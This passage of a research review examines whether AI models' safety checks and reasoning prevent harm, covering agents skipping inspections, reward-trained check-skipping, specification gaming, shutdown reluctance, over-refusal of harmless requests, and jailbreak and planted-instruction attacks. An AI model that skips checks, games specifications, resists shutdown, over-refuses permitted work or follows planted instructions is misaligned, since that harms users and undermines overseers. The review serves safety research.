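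Tafveez also changed one feature at a time in cases where a model had skipped the inspection. Making the inspection free changed the decision in 91% to 100% of cases, and making the problem more severe changed it in 79% to 100%. Raising the chance of a problem to 70% changed only 9% of o3's decisions, 19% of GPT-5.5's and 30% of Sonnet's, but 66% of Opus's. Some of the unchanged decisions were presumably right, because models skip most often when the problem is mild. But Sonnet mentioned the higher probability in more than 90% of its new explanations, so anyone reading them would have overestimated how much it affected the decisions.

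The wording of the offer also mattered. Tafveez selected 25 borderline decisions to skip for each model and replaced a vague pile of background records with a report that might exist in the files. Between 48% and 80% of the decisions changed, although the stakes were the same.

Tafveez found little sign that the models avoided inspecting because they would rather not know about problems. Tafveez told them that they would have to fix any problem they found, and that this might delay or cancel the project. GPT-5.5 and Opus still inspected every time when inspection was free. The inspection rate for o3 dropped to 40%, but it recovered to 86% when Tafveez removed the threat of delay or cancellation and kept the duty to fix. Once models had seen a serious finding, they halted in 88% to 100% of the cases that called for it.

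SAFE deducted scenario points for inspecting, not compute. A deduction of 60 points is more than half of what a successful launch earns, while a few hundred tokens of safety reasoning usually cost almost nothing compared with the value of a task. SAFE also gives the model the option to inspect, along with the odds and the payoffs, whereas a working agent has to think of checking on its own.

### How training puts a price on checking

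A model that decides whether to run a safety check doesn't pay for the compute, but its training can still discourage it from checking. The length penalty in MOSAIC does this explicitly. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can have the same effect without anyone intending it.

Researchers built 1,295 harmless tasks in which, in about 12% of runs, a hidden hazard turns the obvious action into an irreversible disaster. The agent can discover the hazard only by checking, and each check slightly lowers its reward. Suppose a check deducts 2 points, and a disaster deducts 15 but happens one time in ten. Skipping the check loses 1.5 points on average, which is less than the 2 points for checking, so training that maximises the average reward teaches the agent to skip.

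Dong and colleagues trained three small open models with GRPO, a common method that scores each attempt against others at the same task. In runs where the hazard was present, all three models caused harm more often after training, with rates rising from between 79% and 92% to at least 99%. When the penalty for disasters was eight times as large, they still caused harm in at least 94% of these runs. GRPO rescales the scores within each group of attempts, which cancels most of the increase in the penalty.

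TAP gives the worst attempts in each group much more weight, so that a rare disaster isn't lost in the average. It reduced the rate of harm to between 57% and 82%, and the agents completed nearly as many tasks as with GRPO. On a second benchmark, where an agent could ask permission for a small penalty, one model stopped causing harm. These are large improvements, but on the main benchmark even the best agent did damage in more than half of the dangerous runs. The results also show that when the split is left to the model, the people who chose its training objective in effect determine it, whether or not they were thinking about safety checks.

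### Do models notice the risk?

An agent can't spend more compute on checking a dangerous action unless it recognises the danger. In *AURA-EVAL*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 1,249 situations. Each situation stops just before a risky step, and the model has to give its next thought and action. They made many of the situations by changing one feature of an existing case. In one case, a user asks an agent to switch off a computer at midnight. The computer is running video-editing software in the original version and an intensive-care monitor in the changed one.

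The strongest models acted unsafely in only 5% to 7% of situations where they could safely do what the user wanted. When they had to warn, ask or refuse instead, the rate was 27% to 40%, and for general open models it was 58% to 83%. Models most commonly acted unsafely by carrying out the request without writing anything about the risk. Recognising the risk helped, but Llama-3.1-8B still acted unsafely about half the time when its reasoning spelled out what could go wrong.

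Shang and colleagues took cases that a model had handled safely and removed the chance for anyone to review the action before it took effect. The stakes are higher when nobody can stop an action, so it deserves more care, but the actions became unsafe in 45 of the 86 cases. This may be partly because the change also removed an easy safe option. In one example, models that had first held back from sending customers' data outside the company sent it once the user had approved the transfer in advance and gone offline. Language models judged which actions were safe, and they agreed with human reviewers in 79% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

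In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) let agents act instead of stopping them at the decisive moment. They gave 13 models 716 coding tasks in isolated project folders and examined the commands the agents ran and the state they left behind. They left out runs in which the agent failed at the task or refused it needlessly. In the remaining runs, the safest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did something harmful 54.7% of the time, compared with 63.9% for GPT-5.4 and 84.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released several models since.

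The agents usually caused harm even when the project folder contained evidence that the obvious action was unsafe. In 241 of the tasks, this evidence was in a comment, a settings file or some other document, and the average rate of harm on these tasks was 82.5%, the highest of the three types. In 9% of its harmful runs, Opus 4.6 recognised the problem too late and refused to continue after it had already done the damage.

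SABER also shows why an outside selector would struggle if it looked only at commands. The same database reset command is routine on a developer's test copy but disastrous on the live one. In tasks where an attacker had hidden instructions in the project's files, about a third of the harmful runs caused damage through a combination of steps, which a selector could miss if it scored each step separately.

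### What to leave to the model

These results weigh against letting the model alone decide which actions to check. Models often fail to notice danger, and some tend not to look for it when looking has a downside. They are much better at responding to evidence of danger once they have it. It would be sensible for a rule outside the model to trigger checks on high-stakes actions and give the model the findings. The model could add checks but not remove them.

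Training should then avoid penalizing the model for being careful. In SAFE, removing the penalty for inspection reversed nearly every decision to skip it. A provider could similarly exclude safety reasoning from its length penalties, at least in models that mark it separately, as MOSAIC's do. The provider would have to watch for models that put ordinary work in the exempt section to avoid the penalty.

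The outside rule needs an estimate of the stakes that doesn't depend on the model noticing them. Zhang and colleagues propose a fixed severity score for each tool, based on facts an auditor could verify, such as whether the tool can change data or move money and how sensitive the data is. The controller multiplies this score by the size of the action, so deleting 10,000 records counts for more than deleting one.

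Someone still has to set those scores. The provider can supply defaults for common tools, but only the business running the agent knows which of its databases is live and which is a test copy. However, a business could set its scores too low to save compute, so the case for letting a regulator set minimum scores is strongest for actions that could harm outsiders.

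## Does longer reasoning make a model safer?

The economic case for a legal minimum assumes that using more compute for safety checks prevents harm. External checks such as Anthropic's classifiers clearly can prevent it. It is harder to tell whether longer reasoning by the model itself does, partly because most experiments have varied how long a model reasons overall, not how long it reasons about safety. In these experiments, longer reasoning has made models much harder to trick in some situations, made little difference in others, and sometimes made models less safe.

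### Harder to trick

The best-known evidence in favour comes from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and varied how much the models reasoned, as a user does by changing the effort setting. They did not train the models to resist the attacks or describe the attacks to them.

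Many of the tests had a clear right answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted a wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one, and filled the passage with examples of the model giving that answer. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of examples, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the model read web pages in which an attacker had hidden instructions.

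One exception was an attack meant to make the model give seven times the correct answer. A model that hardly reasoned was safe because it could not do the arithmetic. The attack worked once the model reasoned a little more, then failed again when it reasoned much longer.

Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break its policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. The testers worked at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced, and collected 20 successful prompts at each. The researchers then tried each level's prompts on the other four.

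| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Breaking the model took roughly twice as many attempts on average at the highest level of reasoning as at the lowest, which is useful but far from eliminating successful attacks. The averages are also rough. If each attempt succeeds independently of the others, an average over 20 successes has a standard error of about 2 attempts at the lowest level and 5 at the highest, so the difference between those two averages is only about twice its standard error. The averages at the three middle levels hardly differ.

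Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the exercise on 12 open models with a cruder method. They set budgets from 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. If a model reached its budget, they made it answer at once, and if it was about to stop early, they added "Wait" to keep it reasoning.

With the largest reasoning budget, QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 75% of the time, up from about 35% with the smallest. It kept a secret key from an attacker about 80% of the time, up from about 60%. But longer reasoning made little difference when users directly asked for something harmful. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of harmful requests whatever its budget.

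The study used the same models and method in both kinds of test, so neither can explain this contrast. Wu and colleagues point out that in the tests with planted instructions, the prompt explicitly told the model not to follow any other instructions. More reasoning gave the model more chances to notice and apply that rule. A harmful request comes with no such rule, so the model has to judge for itself whether the request is acceptable.

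### Requests that call for judgment

Zaremba and colleagues found the same limit. They gave another language model a list of harmful requests and let it reword each one up to 25 times, learning from its failures. However long the target model reasoned, the attacker succeeded within a few attempts, usually just by removing the signs of bad intent. Many of the requests sought information that also has legitimate uses, so the reworded versions might not have broken any policy, and a model that answered them was arguably behaving correctly.

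They compare the model to a judge, who applies a clear law more reliably when given time but cannot use that time to make a vague law clear. In tests that applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 forbidden requests, however, more reasoning improved the models' resistance almost steadily. Tests that use a fixed list of attacks may therefore overstate how much longer reasoning helps against people who adapt their attacks.

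Some requests are clearly harmful, but only once the model has worked out what they mean. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) scattered fragments of harmful requests through 64,000 tokens of unrelated text. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b did not fully carry out the request 12% of the time at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. When the text stated the request in one piece, that figure was 98% at the model's default settings. So extra reasoning can help a great deal when the model would otherwise miss the harm, but it doesn't fully make up for the request being hidden.

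Attackers can also interfere with the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to trick. The prompt was much less effective on o1-preview. They suggest that a monitor could detect unusually short reasoning.

### Decisions that come before the reasoning

If a model deliberates about safety, its reasoning should sometimes change the outcome. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) looked for such changes in four open models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b) and found that the outcome was largely settled before the reasoning began.

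They first trained a linear probe, the same kind of tool that Anthropic uses in its classifiers, on the model's internal values at the first reasoning token. Given a request the model later refused and one it later answered, the probe scored the refused one higher 84% to 95% of the time. It correctly predicted whether the model would refuse or comply 76% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The first word itself barely helped predict the outcome. The signal became strong just as the model finished reading the request.

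That could simply mean that many requests are easy to judge. Ri and colleagues therefore cut the reasoning off partway and had the model produce eight final responses from the same starting point. If q is the fraction of those responses that are refusals, the disagreement among them is

4q(1 − q)

which is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. Eight coin flips would average 0.875. After only a fifth of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2 for every model, which is about what q = 0.95 would give. It fell further as more of the reasoning was fixed.

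They also compared each model with its reasoning switched on and off, 32 times per request. Between 70% and 97% of requests got the same majority verdict either way. Where the verdict changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. With reasoning on, three of the models answered more of both kinds, while gpt-oss-20b refused more of both. Reasoning changed how cautious the models were but didn't make them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

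Some of the reasoning looked like real deliberation. In 15% to 34% of cases, the text shifted between supporting refusal and supporting an answer. Between 71% and 92% of those shifts had no measurable effect on the final response. The rest nearly always moved the response in the same direction as the text, so effective deliberation appears to occur in these models, but rarely.

This is strong evidence against using longer reasoning to improve refusals, at least in models like these. It is weaker evidence against reasoning about safety at all, because a model can complete a good safety check in the first fifth of its reasoning, and the rest might then add nothing. The four models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the study covers only whether a model refuses, not how an agent behaves over many steps.

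In older chat models, researchers could switch off refusal by removing a single pattern from the model's internal values. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that this technique is less reliable on reasoning models and damages their other abilities. This seems at odds with the idea that a reasoning model makes a simple, early decision about whether to refuse, but a probe may still be able to predict the decision early even if the model doesn't make it in any one place.

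### When more reasoning does harm

In a few experiments, longer reasoning made behaviour worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Gema, Hägele and colleagues asked models about being shut down. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its responses expressing willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47%. Most models' results on the safety tests stayed about the same.

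That drop is hard to interpret. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to dismiss the question by writing that it had no sense of self-preservation, whereas with more reasoning it wrote at length about being reluctant to stop. The experiment measured only what the model wrote about itself, and nobody tried to turn it off. But it does show, as Gema and colleagues conclude, that a safety test run only at low effort can miss something that appears at high effort.

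*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measures behaviour more directly. Specification gaming means exploiting a flaw in how somebody has set or scored a task instead of doing what they wanted. All the models did this more often at high effort than at low effort, which for Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro meant 16,000 and 2,480 reasoning tokens respectively. The error bars overlapped in three of six comparisons, so some of the individual differences could be noise. But if effort made no difference and the comparisons were independent, all six would show more gaming at high effort only one time in 64. Every model also had at least one task on which more reasoning reduced the gaming. Longer reasoning presumably makes a model better both at finding loopholes and at noticing that it shouldn't use them.

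Reasoning text can be dangerous in itself if an attacker can read it. Wu and colleagues give a simple argument. If each token has at least a probability p of being harmful, such as part of a secret key, the chance that at least one of L tokens is harmful is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

With p at 1 in 10,000, that probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In their test of planted instructions, the share of cases in which R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning stayed free of the planted instruction fell from about 90% to under 20% over that range. The measure is harsh, because a model may have to mention a bad instruction in order to reject it. Most large providers also hide the raw reasoning, but this offers less protection when agents use tools while they reason, because a tool call can do damage before the model writes its final answer.

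The clearest harm comes from delay. In *RT-Safe*, which puts agents on city streets in a simulator that keeps running while they think, raising reasoning effort above the default increased collisions from 40.7 to 62.0 per run on the most crowded streets. The whole increase came from collisions while the agent was thinking, which rose from 34.3 to 56.1. Collisions while it was moving fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9, so its decisions may have improved a little.

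A model can think for much longer and gain little. When Claude Fable went from medium to higher effort, its average response time rose from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds, but the distance it covered along the route per decision rose only from 1.69 to 1.88 metres. When the simulator froze the world during thinking, all eight models at their default effort averaged just 3.3 collisions per run.

The absolute numbers probably overstate the danger, because real pedestrians would usually walk around a stationary robot. But any agent whose surroundings change by the second would still need fast safety checks. A law meant to prevent accidents could cause them if it made such an agent reason for a minimum time before each action.

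### Computing less per token

Providers can also save compute without shortening the reasoning. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Meta's Llama-3-8B, and some systems skip layers for tokens that don't seem to need them. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) found that two such systems were much less safe than the full model. On one set of harmful requests, the full model gave a harmful response 8.33% of the time, against 41.67% and 31.25% for the versions that skipped layers.

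When Li and Harris restored skipped layers one at a time, some made the model safer and others made it less safe. Restoring layers while the model read the request helped more consistently than restoring them while it wrote the answer. This fits Ri and colleagues' finding that the refusal signal appeared just as the model finished reading. The match is only suggestive, because the Llama model is an older kind that answers without reasoning first.

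Li and Harris then trained a system to take safety into account when skipping layers. It did about a quarter less computation than the worse of the two earlier systems and responded harmfully 30.21% of the time, compared with 41.67% for that earlier system. The new system was therefore safer with less compute, but it was still more than three times as likely as the full model to respond harmfully. On a separate test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, it refused 4%, while the earlier system refused 12%.

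### More reasoning or more safety reasoning

These findings conflict less once the total amount of reasoning is separated from the part of it that concerns safety. Let R be the number of reasoning tokens and s the fraction of them spent on safety. The model's safety deliberation is then

S = s × R

Raising the effort setting makes the model reason more, but nobody has set the share of that reasoning that goes to safety. If total reasoning doubles and the share halves, the user pays for twice as much reasoning and gets the same amount of safety deliberation. In the arithmetic tests, ignoring the attacker was part of doing the task properly, so almost any careful reasoning helped. In a long coding job, nearly all the extra reasoning might go into the code.

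The effort setting is imprecise even for R. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), a study of eight models on four benchmarks, reports that effort levels don't behave like an ordered scale, and calls on providers to specify what each level controls. OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a short summary of the company's o1 study, also acknowledges that OpenAI had imperfect control over how much the models reasoned. OpenAI did not try to teach the models to use the extra compute wisely.

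*RAPO* (2026) measures the share of a model's reasoning that concerns safety by classifying each sentence. On one set of disguised harmful requests, that share was 27.9% when the model refused and 15.7% when the attack succeeded. The share fell as attacks became more complex. The decision to refuse could itself raise the share, since a model that is going to refuse has little else to write about, so these results don't show that more safety reasoning causes more refusals.

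The reasoning that Fu and colleagues examined shows the possible mechanism in more detail. They tested gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of the model in their effort experiment, on harmful requests hidden in 16,000 tokens of text.

| Effort | Average length of reasoning | Safe responses | Responses that missed the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% |
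| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% |

The remaining responses, which made up 20.3% of the total at low effort and 10% at high, came with a warning but helped anyway.

In one published example, the prompt contained a hidden request for a way to exploit a software flaw. At low reasoning effort, the model went straight to planning its answer. At medium effort, it considered its policy, wrongly decided that the answer was allowed, and helped. It went through the policy carefully enough to refuse only at high effort. A single example is weak evidence, but this one suggests that a model can skip safety deliberation entirely at low effort, and that a little deliberation may not be enough.

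### What training adds

Extra reasoning also helps some models more than others. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) notes that the benefit OpenAI found fades when attackers use images or have access to a model's internal workings. It proposes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble what the model saw in training. A model can apply a safety rule to an unfamiliar combination of familiar things, but not to something it can't interpret.

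The tests in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* support this for models that take images. One open model gained little from more reasoning when attackers tampered with its input. After researchers strengthened the part that processes images, the same increase in reasoning made the model much harder to attack. Models that were already robust gained the most, and differences in model size did not explain the pattern. This is awkward for regulators, because a uniform minimum of reasoning would help vulnerable models less than already robust ones.

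Training also affects whether a model uses its reasoning to decide how to respond. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, gave four open models 1,000 harmful requests and found that safety reasoning was often a "rubber stamp". Either the model never seriously considered the harmful reading of the request, or it did and then gave a less safe answer. In mathematics, by comparison, reasoning helps because a model can follow a wrong idea, notice the mistake and recover.

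Kim and Kumar tried to teach a small model the same skill. On harmful requests, they rewarded it for exploring the harmful reading in its reasoning, up to a cap, and separately for giving a safe final answer. On harmless requests, they rewarded helpfulness. The model balanced safety against needless refusals better than others of its size, including one trained with TARS, which teaches models to reason longer about ambiguous requests. It performed about as well as a TARS model more than four times as large.

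So training can make safety reasoning more useful without making it longer. But this method deliberately puts harmful material into the reasoning, which is a drawback given what Wu and colleagues found. A provider that used it would have to keep that reasoning away from users and from any tools the model can call while reasoning.

### Varying safety deliberation alone

None of this shows how much safety a provider would gain by adding safety deliberation and changing nothing else. Ri and colleagues come closest to testing this, with three methods that insert text about safety into a model's reasoning. The simplest, SafePath, adds a short safety reminder at the start. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused without and with the reminder, and the gap in refusal rates between harmful and harmless requests, in percentage points.

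| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.1% to 31.8% | 6.0% to 13.5% | 7.1 to 18.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 29.4% to 69.3% | 21.2% to 49.1% | 8.2 to 20.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 52.7% to 68.1% | 38.5% to 71.9% | 14.2 to −3.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.5% to 77.5% | 44.9% to 48.8% | 28.6 to 28.7 |

Ri and colleagues conclude that such methods mostly trade one error for the other. That fits gpt-oss-20b, but Phi-4-Reasoning did worse, ending up refusing harmless requests more often than harmful ones. Olmo did better than the conclusion suggests. A model that answers nearly everything can somewhat widen the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests just by becoming more cautious. In the standard statistical model of such decisions, which assumes bell-shaped distributions, caution alone could have raised Olmo's gap to about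 10 points, but it reached 20. For Qwen the limit is about 17, so caution could account for nearly all of the change.

The reminders did not clearly increase deliberation, though. Under SafePath, the back-and-forth in the reasoning fell by at least 40% in all four models. An opening sentence about safety may determine the model's response instead of prompting it to think.

Training a model to do more safety reasoning has also given mixed results. The *RAPO* training method rewards a model for matching the amount of its safety analysis to the risk of the request. When Ri and colleagues applied it to Olmo, the model complied with 17.7% of harmful requests instead of 70.6%, but refused 49.9% of harmless ones instead of 21.2%. On gpt-oss-20b, the method made both errors more common.

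A cleaner experiment would hold the reasoning about the task constant and vary how much the same model deliberates about safety, say 0, 100, 400 and 1,600 tokens. The model would have to write that deliberation itself, since giving it someone else's reminder would test something different. A control group would get equally long reasoning about something irrelevant, in case any extra text changes the answer. The requests would range from openly harmful to harmless but alarming, and some would be agents' tasks in which the danger isn't obvious. The researchers would score harm, needless refusals and the quality of the work separately, and repeat the experiment on models with different safety training.

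It is not clear that anyone has run such an experiment, but it would not need to be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful responses from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

requests. For a fall from 10% to 7%, that is about 1,350, roughly half the number of harmful requests that Ri and colleagues used. Controlling the deliberation would be harder than finding the requests. Agents trained with MOSAIC would be a good place to start, since researchers could remove or lengthen the marked safety blocks and leave the plan before each one as it was.

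## Do safety checks make the work worse?

Safety measures can make a model's work worse in four ways. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may lower its accuracy on ordinary problems. Reasoning about safety may use up tokens the model needed for the task. Every check also takes time. Finally, a cautious model may refuse harmless requests.

A run-time setting could change how many tokens and how much time a model uses for safety deliberation, but turning that deliberation off wouldn't restore accuracy the model lost in training. Most over-refusal also comes from training, though a badly placed run-time check can add to it.

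### The first measurements

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave its name to the accuracy that reasoning models lose through safety training. The paper studied a simplified version of how companies build these models, in which a chat model is trained first to reason and then to refuse harmful requests. The researchers downloaded models that had already learned to reason and did the safety training themselves, making five passes through 1,000 examples.

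The study compared two sets of examples, both made up only of harmful requests that are refused. In DirectRefusal, which was built for the study, the reasoning before the refusal is always the single line "I should not answer this question!" In the examples from SafeChain, an existing dataset, the reasoning discusses the request at length.

The main model tested was s1.1-32B, a reasoning version of the chat model Qwen-32B-Instruct. The accuracy figures below are averages over AIME problems, other competition mathematics (MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

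| Stage | Average accuracy | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After safety training with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal cost 30.91 points of accuracy and SafeChain 7.09. After DirectRefusal, the model did worse than it had before anyone taught it to reason.

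There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The AIME test has only 30 problems, so the 10-point drop under SafeChain is a difference of three problems. The moderation model that scored the answers also counted some mild ones as harmful, including, in one published example, an answer telling a user what the f-word is in Spanish. Huang and colleagues note that their results may not carry over to reinforcement learning, because they used only supervised training, in which a model imitates examples.

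The drop in accuracy also varied between models. SafeChain lowered a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only about one point, but it also improved safety less, cutting harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO32B, lost eight points and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before.

Later work found a much smaller loss of accuracy from the same data. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained five DeepSeek models with DirectRefusal. Average accuracy on mathematics and coding fell by 16.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model but by only 0.3 for the 32-billion one. The original 31-point loss is therefore better read as an example of what can go wrong than as the typical effect of safety training.

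### Labelling every step or correcting one mistake

How a model learns to reason about safety also matters. *Reasoning-to-Defend* (2025) introduces R2D, which trains a model on another model's reasoning and teaches it to label each step as safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared R2D on Qwen3-8B with two methods of their own, Safety Recomposition and Safety Backtrack.

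| Training | Average accuracy | AIME | Coding | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.28% | 77.5% | 92.7% | 41.7% |
| R2D | 61.43% | 47.9% | 67.7% | 13.5% |
| Safety Recomposition | 79.89% | 76.3% | 93.9% | 11.5% |
| Safety Backtrack | 80.78% | 77.5% | 93.9% | 11.5% |

Mao and colleagues first looked at how reasoning models come to give harmful answers. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model's reasoning identified the harm and then justified helping anyway. In more than half of those cases, the justification was that a warning would be enough.

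Their methods therefore change only the part of the reasoning where this happens. Safety Recomposition keeps the part where the model recognizes the risk and has the model rewrite what follows. Safety Backtrack leaves the flawed reasoning in place and adds a self-check after it. The model then trains only on the self-check and the answer, so it learns to correct the mistake without learning to make it. When Mao and colleagues also trained on the flawed reasoning, the success rate of one kind of attack rose from 27% to 60%.

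Mao and colleagues think R2D did so badly because labelling every step disrupts how a model normally solves problems. That is plausible, but the training text also came from different sources. Qwen generated most of it for the two gentler methods, while another model generated R2D's, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from shorter reasoning. Mao and colleagues found that STAR-1, another safety dataset, made models write much less on GPQA and AIME problems, while their own methods hardly changed the length. After STAR-1 training, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model also checked its work 2.1 times per AIME problem, down from 2.5. If shorter reasoning is the cause, a user might recover some accuracy by raising the effort setting, though these experiments didn't test that. Any accuracy recovered this way would require extra compute, which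 Leike proposes to measure.

### Attempts to remove the tax

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the wording of the training examples caused the problem. Another model or a person usually writes these examples, so training on them pulls a model away from its own way of reasoning. In distribution-grounded refinement, the model first rewrites the reasoning and the answer in its own words, then trains on the result. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on its instructions, training uses the original text instead.

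Training s1.1-7B on the DirectRefusal examples in their original wording cut its average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. Training it on rewritten examples reduced accuracy only to 48.7%, and the model still responded safely to 96.3% of harmful requests, compared with 99.5% after training on the original wording. Rewriting recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy lost with DirectRefusal, but only a fifth of the accuracy lost with STAR-1.

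In another experiment, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as the share of rewritten examples increased from 0% to 100%, which supports the explanation. The figures are rough, though, since what appears to be the same training on 600 examples in their original wording gave 29.0% accuracy in that experiment and 16.4% in another.

Xie and colleagues also tried QLoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. With rewritten examples, accuracy was 59.2%, slightly higher than before training, and 98.7% of responses to harmful requests were safe. QLoRA with the original wording didn't lower accuracy either, but safety stayed at 38.3%, so this training seems to have had almost no effect.

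In and colleagues blame the order of the reasoning instead. Reasoning models learn to restate a problem and then solve it, and they do the same with harmful requests, even though they can recognise these as harmful almost perfectly when asked. In and colleagues trained a model, R1-ALT, that briefly judges whether a request is harmful after restating it and before solving it. If the request is harmful, the model stops reasoning there; otherwise it solves the problem as usual. The training set has about 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones.

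Across seven models, this method reduced compliance with harmful requests from between 70% and 90% to between 4% and 19%. Average accuracy rose by up to 2 points on five of the models and fell by 1.1 and 3.1 points on the other two. The safety reasoning is also brief. In an efficiency test, R1-ALT used an average of 69 tokens per query, presumably on harmful requests, since a mathematics problem would need more.

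*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning. Another model, GPT-4o, scores each attempt on whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether they agree with each other, and whether the answer offers something useful beyond a refusal. Sun and colleagues call these scores verifiable rewards because GPT-4o works from written guidelines for each prompt, but the scores still depend on GPT-4o's judgment. SAVeR² trains at the same time on mathematics, coding and general problems, many of which have answers a program can check.

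SAVeR² also tries to stop safety training from undoing what the model has learned about reasoning. At each training step, let g_s be the change to the weights that most improves safety and g_r the change that most improves reasoning. If the two pull against each other, so that g_s · g_r is negative, the method replaces g_s with

g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) × g_r

The correction removes the part of the safety step that would harm reasoning. Suppose a model has only two weights, with g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−0.6, 0.8). The corrected step is (0, 0.8), which no longer opposes g_r and keeps 80% of its original length. The protection is exact only for very small steps, and it covers only the kinds of problem in the training data.

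The table gives average accuracy before and after safety training for some of the models. The three studies used different tests, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Method | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten examples (Xie and colleagues) | s1.1-7B | 57.8% | 48.7% |
| Rewritten examples (Xie and colleagues) | s1.1-32B | 68.4% | 60.1% |
| Rewritten examples with QLoRA (Xie and colleagues) | s1.1-7B | 57.8% | 59.2% |
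| Added harm judgment (In and colleagues) | DeepSeek 7B | 72.6% | 69.5% |
| Added harm judgment (In and colleagues) | DeepSeek 32B | 76.0% | 78.0% |
| SAVeR² (Sun and colleagues) | DeepSeek 7B | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| SAVeR² (Sun and colleagues) | DeepSeek 14B | 73.4% | 73.8% |
| SAVeR², general knowledge only (Sun and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1 671B | 86.6% | 85.3% |

Each group reports at least one case with no average loss, but none avoided a loss in every case. Sun and colleagues write that they effectively eliminate the tax, yet their 7-billion-parameter model lost six points on one coding test. Gains on other tests mostly offset that loss in the average, and some of those gains may come from SAVeR²'s extra practice at mathematics and coding. Changes of a point or two mean little. In the study by In and colleagues, for example, one AIME problem moves the average by 0.8 points.

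Other remedies are at an earlier stage. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) trains the model to make its safety decision before it starts to reason, which would leave the reasoning free for the task. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) make 30 slightly altered copies of a model in each round and score them for safety and helpfulness. They then shift the model's weights towards those of the better copies, while also pulling the weights back towards the original model's. With only 30 training prompts, this method made a small model safer and largely kept its accuracy in mathematics. They leave open whether it would work as well elsewhere.

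### Refusing harmless work

A model that refuses too much can become less useful even if it keeps all its skill at mathematics. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of someone asking how to "kill a python process", which means stopping a computer program. A model that has learned to react to the word "kill" may refuse.

The remedies for lost accuracy often made models refuse more harmless requests. Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless requests before safety training and 47.7% after it. Adding harmless requests to the training brought that down to 22.3%, still nearly five times the original rate. With R1-ALT, the five DeepSeek models refused between 11% and 70% of the questions in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous, up from 2% or less.

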